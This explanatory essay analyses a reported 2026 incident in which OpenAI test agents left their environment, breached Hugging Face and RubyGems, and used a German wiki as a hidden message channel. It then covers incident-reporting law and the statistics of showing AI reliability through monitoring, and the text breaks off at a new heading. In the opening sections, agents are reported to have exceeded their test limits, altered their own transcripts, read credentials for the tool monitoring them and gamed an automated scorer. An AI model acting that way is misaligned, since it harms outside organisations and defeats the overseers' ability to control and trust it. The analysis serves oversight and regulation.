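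OpenAI writes that one team saw some of the agents' message exchange in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the exchange and its significance. The delay in acting on this warning made the problem worse, because the research model kept training while its agents could reach one another and the internet. OpenAI found that the training sometimes rewarded the agents for tampering with their surroundings, so the model it was testing by July had practised the behaviour its staff had noticed in May.

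On 27 June the responders identified the right source and had only to decide whether to stop the test. They let it run, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the test asked models to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked normal. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of the models or of OpenAI's employees. This omission matters because the remedy depends on why the test continued. Staff need better guidance if they misjudged the danger, or managers who will support a halt if they feared delaying a project.

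On 5 July staff did act, but they treated the problem as a software flaw. They fixed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later with the same research model. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. The repair had closed one route but had not removed the agents' reason to look for another.

Monitoring also failed to alert OpenAI that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and the company learned of this only a week after the intrusion ended. The alarm on 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network. Staff discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day, when they found access credentials belonging to its users and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company would have settled the matter so quickly using only its own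 records. Still, a halt after any of the three earlier warnings would probably have prevented or at least delayed the breach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The summary comes closer to admitting fault, and the dates support its wording.

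OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. It already had such monitors, but they were not running on the July test. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing rules on who must be told about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is building software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

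In June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a test should stop unless somebody can show that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. But staff who thought a halt was unnecessary might also have rated the alert less severe, which would have let the test continue without breaking the rule.

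OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some wrote that it was unethical. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour. They should therefore do well on this case, but the next incident may look different. The earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test.

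OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of false alarms these monitors raise in ordinary work. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from a European think tank, warns that nobody has yet solved the base-rate problem (the large number of false alarms when real incidents are rare) for oversight that relies on models' reasoning. Staff who must pause a costly experiment for every unresolved alert may learn to resolve alerts quickly, and some of those dismissals will be wrong.

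### The outside review

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three reviewers took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged.

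The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The reviewers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, and gave them far more data. Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. A two-day review would therefore have given the public a worse account, and readers might not have known that it was worse.

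The reviewers checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel.

The reviewers found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, so an investigator should check a transcript against a record that the agents could not reach. The alterations they found were all small, obvious trials. More careful ones would have been harder to spot, so the true share may be higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the secrets the agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. If AI systems can reach the tools that monitor them, a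 company can't treat an absence of alerts as evidence that nothing happened.

The reviewers could not read millions of words in six days, so they also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the analysis. The model produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

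The review's most serious limit was its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the models and their behaviour, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its planned remedies. No outsider therefore examined why the May warning led to no action or why the test continued after 27 June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review, but the reviewers were free to state whether any removal mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

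Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions it gave the agents. In September, the public learned of an earlier incident, which brought harsher criticism. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI had known about this incident before the Hugging Face breach and kept it out of the review. The reviewers knew that agents had used unapproved message channels during training since May, but those events were outside their remit. Reviewers can report honestly on everything they examine and still leave readers thinking that an incident was more isolated than it was.

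### Three incidents and three kinds of disclosure

OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face incident quickly. Commission officials quoted in a news report on Euronext's website said that OpenAI had informed them before it went public. That was by 21 July, a day after OpenAI discovered the connection and well within the code of practice's five-day limit. The officials said that Anthropic had also informed them before going public. Anthropic announced, days after OpenAI's announcement, that its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

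OpenAI handled the "wiki incident" differently. In the spring, its agents began writing to a dormant German-language wiki for software developers, and they used it to pass messages to one another for about two months. Counts of their posts range from 15,000 to 18,000. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that outside researchers found the posts by searching the open web. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

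Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) also mentions a formal report but gives no date. But on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The outlets may have had different reports in mind. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't check whether OpenAI met the duty to report "without undue delay".

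The third incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. On 12 May its security team announced that it was handling a major attack. Four months later, three of the researchers who had exposed the wiki incident attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed on 11 September that its agents had targeted the site during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI's software targeted another site before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

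The researchers said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems of its role in the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure of monitoring and the second a failure of reporting, and nobody outside the company can tell which occurred.

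Some evidence supports the first explanation. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' past activity month by month, working backwards from the July breach. The review may not have reached May when the researchers published. By late September it had led OpenAI to notify dozens of outside organisations. It had also found 53 cases in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI had records of all this activity, but apparently nobody searched them for it until after the July breach.

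The search also shows why it matters how long companies keep logs. If OpenAI had kept its records for only six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, it would have deleted the May records in November.

In mid-September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that go against its developer's intentions. The company had promised the framework when it admitted the wiki incident. A voluntary framework may speed up disclosure, but the company still decides what counts as reportable, which is why Mowshowitz argues that disclosure of such events must be mandatory.

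### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The main legal dispute is over timing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Once the most capable models are on the market, Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never on the market, and OpenAI was using it in an internal test. cep concludes that there was no clear duty to report the incident.

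Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason is that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had reporting duties for that model if it was already on the market in July. A future test could do the same damage with only unreleased models. The duty to report would then depend on which model did the harm, even though that makes no difference to the victim.

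The exemption is sensible because laboratories test for dangerous abilities so that they can deal with them before release, and a duty to report every alarming result would discourage thorough testing. But in July a test affected a company that had not agreed to take part. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", and a regulator might try to rely on those words. However, the Act defines the phrase as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit well with a laboratory test whose effects spread outside. A clearer rule would keep the exemption for contained tests and require a report whenever a test affects an outsider.

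Even if the Act covers the model, it may not cover the event, because Article 55 concerns "serious" incidents. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The wiki had almost no users to harm, and the incident, like the robotaxis' school-bus violations, was closer to a near miss than to a serious incident. It was still a valuable warning, because it showed that agents with ordinary search tasks would set up unapproved channels on other people's websites, months before the public knew of any breach.

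US law was no stricter. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Under California's SB 53, the Hugging Face breach would not count as a reportable loss of control because nobody died or was injured. The law's category for deceptive models fits better because agents altered records, but it covers only deception of the developer. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report.

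### Information requests and subpoenas

A regulator can also request information without waiting for a report. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the recipients, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

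The requests address a gap in the outside review by asking how the laboratories contain and test their models. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a formal request or gives incomplete or misleading information, up to the same limit as for other breaches. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing at all, given its research exemption. The Commission could reply that both companies sell models that the Act plainly covers, and that it needs to know how they keep those models secure. That argument is weaker for questions about an unreleased research model. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, told Euronews that the Act already gives the EU the means to deal with such risks and that the Commission should use them.

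In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer protection law. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, part of an inquiry that began in the summer. They reportedly demand documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

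The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not a model was on the market or an incident met a reporting threshold. If a company assured customers that its tests were secure while its own staff had seen agents escape, the agency could call the assurance deceptive. Its case would be harder against a company that had made no such promise. The subpoenas could still produce evidence that the published reports lack, such as the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed whether to stop the test on 27 June.

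## Can monitoring ever show that a system is reliable?

A failure can be strong evidence against an AI system in use, but a lack of failures is only weak evidence in its favour. For example, OpenAI's agents had to leave their test environment only once to disprove the assumption that it would contain them. Staying inside all summer would not have proved that they would always stay there.

A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. Most reliability claims allow for some failures, so how early a failure occurs also matters. Suppose a provider claims that its tool fails at most once in a million uses. If the tool fails within the first 1,000 uses, the claim is almost certainly false, because a tool that met it would have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of failing so soon. If the tool fails once in the first 500,000 uses, the claim may well be true, because a tool that just met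 it would have a 39% chance of at least one failure by then.

A clean monitoring record can't prove that a system is reliable, because an unreliable system can, by chance, run for a while without failing. The record can only rule out failure rates high enough that someone would probably have seen a failure by now.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for working out what a clean record rules out. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the failure rate at which a clean record would be an unlikely piece of luck:

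(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in a record this long would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and call the shortcut the "rule of three".

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this rate would cause in 10 million uses |
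| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 300 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the record can't show that. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many uses.

A few failures raise the bound less than one might expect, to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. A tool with two failures in 100,000 uses therefore has a much better bound (about 1 in 16,000) than a tool with no failures in 1,000 uses. A buyer who preferred the second tool because it had never failed would be choosing the one with less evidence of reliability.

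### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI, in software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years. To distinguish this system confidently from one ten times worse, testers would have to wait for three failures, or about 342 years.

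*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the requirement is so strict. Even if one critical system has a rate of only 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the most common faults show up first and each later fix removes a rarer one. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

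Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after it has run for *T* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is:

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. In general, a program that has run for *T* hours without a failure has only an even chance of lasting another *T*. Someone who wanted an even chance of a billion hours without a failure would first have to observe a billion such hours.

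This result fits with the rule of three, which follows from the same starting assumptions. The even chance is an average over all the failure rates consistent with the record, whereas 3/*n* is close to the highest of those rates.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. Their million-year test assumes ten inputs a second. If the software received only one input a month, and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the test would take 16 days. They thought this would seldom help with aircraft or factory controls, but many AI systems that make decisions about people fit the exception. The hypothetical hospital's hiring tool scores 1,000 CVs a month and could probably process many years' worth in a day.

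The obstacle is then checking the answers, which Butler and Finelli pointed out often takes longer than producing them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the main doubt had shifted to other matters, such as whether the test setup detects failures. For the hiring tool, a computer can easily check whether a date matches the one on a made-up CV, but no test setup can determine whether a rejected nurse would have been good at her job.

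### What large fleets of robotaxis have shown

Automated cars are the best-studied case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles these cars would have to be driven to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. They used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

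| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it is similar to that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A lower rate than human drivers, if they are really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

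The top row uses the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles). The bottom row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

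Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58, a 95% reduction. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

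These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports required by federal rules, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. So for injuries and ordinary crashes, monitoring has now done what looked impractical in 2016.

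Monitoring has not yet shown that self-driving cars are reliable at avoiding deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and even a fleet that drove that far without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles it needs. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes. It now covers more than 4 million miles a week, according to its summary of its safety data, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

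That estimate assumes the cars are only 20% better than people. A larger improvement is much easier to detect. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, and Waymo could reach that total about a year and a half after June 2026. The exact figure depends on the human death rate on the streets where Waymo drives, which will differ from the national rate.

A combined total can also make the evidence for one place look stronger than it is. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles without a serious-injury crash when it published the summary. A typical human driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of none. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.56 per million miles, two and a half times the human rate of 0.22. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles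 in Atlanta, still without a serious-injury crash, and the upper bound had fallen to 0.35. That was still above the human rate, although Waymo's chart shows a 100% reduction.

The results also vary by type of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into 11 types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. In Waymo's latest data, its cars had 95% fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag, but only 41% fewer rear-end crashes that did. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's overall result. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, so the result there may depend on which crashes one counts.

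*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, considers Waymo's data promising but narrow. A trade association for insurers wants data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

Crashes are unusually easy to monitor because they are hard to miss, companies must report them, mileage is recorded, and there are decades of data on human drivers for comparison. But the crash record can't show that self-driving cars obey the law, since it left out the school-bus violations.

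### How AI breaks the assumptions

The rule of three depends on several assumptions that many AI systems violate. One is that uses are independent. Suppose a hiring tool has processed 100,000 applications with no known failure, in one batch of 100 from each of 1,000 employers. If its faults depend on the employer's application form, it will misread either a whole batch or none of it. The record then amounts to 1,000 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 333 instead of 1 in 33,333.

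Running many copies of a system at once doesn't solve this. Ten thousand chatbots that run for an hour each will not reveal a fault that appears only after two hours of conversation.

The rule also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody could predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly note that an AI system shown to cope with one kind of change, such as blurred images, may not cope with others. Waymo's cities have hardly any snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in snow.

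A small shift in conditions can make a bound much worse. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 applications were photographs of paper CVs. The bound on the failure rate for photographed CVs alone is then 3%. If a new phone app leads 10% of applicants to send photographs, the tool could fail on 0.3% of all applications. That rate is 100 times the bound from the original record but still consistent with that record.

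Updates create a further problem, because the failure-free uses were recorded on the old version. Even a fix for a known fault can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. If the hospital's provider updates its tool every month, each version handles about 1,000 applications, and the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below 1 in 333.

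Restarting the count after every update is too strict when the change is trivial or affects one isolated part. Restarting is more reasonable after retraining, which can alter the model's response to any input, so nobody can tell which part of the old record still applies.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It says that separating them would weaken the statistics, and that it uses other methods to assess each new version before release. Its fleet is large enough for some version-by-version checks. If it released new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. If a version had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 0.125 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. If a version had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be more than 11 times the human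 rate. Most AI providers have far fewer uses per version, or no way of counting them.

The last assumption is that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ, and the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If they notice one failure in ten, the bound is ten times higher.

| Uses without a noticed failure | Bound if people notice every failure | Bound if they notice one in ten |
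| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 33 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 333,333 |

In practice, the share of failures that people notice, *d*, is also uncertain. If an auditor can establish only that it is between 1% and 50%, a cautious bound on the failure rate has to use 1%, which makes the bound 100 times higher than if people noticed every failure. When nobody can notice a failure, as when a hiring tool rejects someone who would have done well, *d* is zero and monitoring gives no bound, however many times the system is used.

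Clean test results may not carry over to real use either, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, as Rao and colleagues noted in March 2026.

These problems do not make a recorded failure any less informative about the version that failed, even if the uses were not independent or a hundred other failures went unnoticed. Poor records therefore weaken evidence that a system is reliable much more than evidence that it is not.

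### Evidence from outside the record

Aviation and nuclear regulators approve software for critical tasks, so they must rely on more than the number of hours it has run without failure. Evidence from design and earlier testing is one source of additional confidence. The simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula treats this evidence as equivalent to *b* hours without failure. If the software has then run for *T* hours without failure, its chance of running another *t* hours without failure is (*b* + *T*) / (*b* + *T* + *t*). If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 9,000 hours, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of running another 1,000, compared with 50% without that evidence.

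Someone has to justify the 9,000, perhaps by pointing to the developer's track record. If a developer has built ten products and all ten met their targets, an observer who began with no opinion would put the chance that the next one will too at 11/12, or 92%. That is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, and it assumes that the new product is much like the old ones.

Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. It is also hard to use on most AI systems, because nobody can fully specify what they should do. For example, a mathematician could prove that the hospital's tool never outputs a score above 100, but not that it identifies good nurses.

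Another approach is to have a second system check the first. If the two fail independently, each on one case in 1,000, both fail on only one case in a million. However, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. If the checker fails on half the cases that the first system gets wrong, both fail on one case in 2,000. Two AI models with similar training data may well fail on the same cases too.

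Butler and Finelli add that an experiment could disprove independence, but no feasible experiment could confirm it at very high levels of reliability, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

When nobody can demonstrate the required level of reliability, regulators may accept evidence of good practice instead. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidance of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good practice and documentation. They thought this provided far less assurance than was needed. In 2011 they added that engineers still had little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improved the chances of success.

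Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but that another part of the standard acknowledges such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

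### Conservative Bayesian assessment

Bayesian methods combine a prior belief with new observations, so an assessor whose prior is too optimistic will reach a conclusion that is too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian methods limit this danger because the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

For example, an assessor may be 90% confident, from design reviews and tests, that a tool fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but have no view about the other 10%. The assessor wants to know whether the tool meets a lower standard of at most one failure in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, a good tool fails exactly once in 100,000 uses and a bad one fails only slightly more often than once in 10,000, because those rates are the hardest to tell apart.

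After 10,000 uses, the good tool has a 90.5% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 36.8% chance. If the record is clean, the assessor's confidence that the tool meets the modest standard is:

(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 96%

The rule of three would require 30,000 clean uses to reach 95% confidence, so the earlier evidence has reduced the number needed by about two thirds. If the assessor had begun with 50% confidence instead of 90%, the final confidence would be only 71%.

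In the same calculation, a clean record of any length doesn't raise the assessor's confidence that the tool meets the stricter standard of one failure in 100,000. In the worst case, a tool that misses this standard does so only slightly, and its record would be almost the same as that of a tool that meets it. To become more confident, the assessor would need evidence for a still stricter claim, or evidence that tools are rarely so close to the standard. A provider therefore can't use the method to turn a vague impression of quality into an impressive number. The method also assumes that failures are independent, that people notice them and that the tool doesn't change.

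### Asking less of the system

A provider can make reliability easier to demonstrate by narrowing the conditions of use. The hospital's tool could accept only CVs typed into a standard form, for nursing posts, and pass everything else to a recruiter. Each use without a fault would then be better evidence about the next, and the two-column fault could not arise. But the tool would handle fewer CVs, and the provider would need evidence that it correctly identifies the cases it should pass on.

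The required reliability can also be lower if a failure does little harm and somebody can undo it. If an office can accept one bad summary in 100, 300 checked summaries without an error are enough to support using the tool, but they would provide very little support if the tool could cause a death.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the harm from a system's failures by adding safeguards outside it. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s that did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, if an AI agent prepares payments, a simple, separate program could block any payment above €100. Monitoring would still be needed to establish how often the agent makes mistakes, but each mistaken payment could cost at most €100. Small mistakes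 could still add up, so the program would also need a daily limit.

### Which systems monitoring can show to be reliable

Whether a system has been used enough times to judge its reliability depends on the failure rate that people can accept. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 96 failures to measure a rate to within 20%, for any system. Better systems are much harder to measure because they fail less often. A tool that fails once in ten uses produces 96 failures in about 960 uses, while one that fails once in a million needs about 96 million.

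Monitoring works well when a system has many similar uses, its failures soon become obvious, and one version stays in service long enough to build up a record. An AI weather model meets these conditions for everyday temperatures, but less so for rare storms. Robotaxis meet them for injuries. The hospital's tool could also meet them for extracting employment dates, because a person can check the dates against the CV. If a recruiter checked 3,000 randomly chosen CVs processed by one version and found no errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that the tool misreads the dates on fewer than one in 1,000 of the CVs it currently receives.

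Monitoring can support a claim that a particular version of a sepsis model is reliable at a particular hospital, especially if the hospital first runs the model without showing clinicians its output. Monitoring can also expose some errors in the hiring tool's rejections, but it can't establish that the rejections are reliable, because no one learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

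Monitoring also cannot show that systems are reliable if they could, rarely, do catastrophic harm, particularly when their makers update them often. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests of an AI agent and finds no escape. Even if the tests are independent and the laboratory would notice every escape, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 3,333. If it then runs 100,000 tests a year with the same agent, there could be as many as 30 escapes a year. The laboratory would probably replace the agent with a more capable model long before it had enough evidence to rule them out.

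## What should regulators do when reliability cannot be verified?

Regulators often have to decide about a system before anyone knows how reliable it is. Refusing every such system would block useful ones, while allowing them all would leave the public to find out which ones are bad. The four main views on how to proceed differ mostly in who bears the risk in the meantime.

Benefits-fraud software is a hard test for all of these approaches, because the people it wrongly accuses seldom contest the decision. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

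Suppose a benefits agency buys a similar model to compare claimants' declared earnings with employers' records, and accuses 10,000 people a year based on the results. The agency demands repayment and a penalty, and treats anyone who doesn't answer its letter as guilty. The model is wrong in 6,000 cases, usually because it spreads a lump-sum payment over weeks when the claimant had no work. Only 120 of those 6,000 people appeal, and the agency clears 100 of them. Its files therefore show 100 reversals out of 10,000 accusations, an apparent error rate of 1% when the real rate is 60%.

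In this case, payslips provide ground truth by showing what a claimant earned and when. The agency doesn't look at them because it treats an unanswered letter as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Release, watch and correct

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, holds that developers are responsible for making their products safe. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were overblown and "becoming a panic". OpenAI takes a milder version of this position in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It recommends agreeing on some safeguards now and strengthening them with experience, but it also wants public institutions to evaluate models before release.

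The best argument for early release is that, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes, real use can expose faults that tests miss. Delay also harms people. If one in five of caseworkers' accusations is wrong, and a new model would reduce that to one in twenty, a year spent waiting for proof means 1,500 extra wrong accusations for every 10,000 made.

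Supporters add that records are cheap, which is true of storing them but less true of examining them as they arrive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Monitoring fails in the fraud case because the agency learns of mistakes only from people who appeal, and most don't. It could log every accusation perfectly and still see an error rate of 1%. Lawsuits are also an uncertain remedy, and even one that succeeded years later would not undo a bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues found that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a verdict under US product liability law. Judges doubted whether software was a "product" and tended to treat the losses it caused as contract matters.

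### Proof before release

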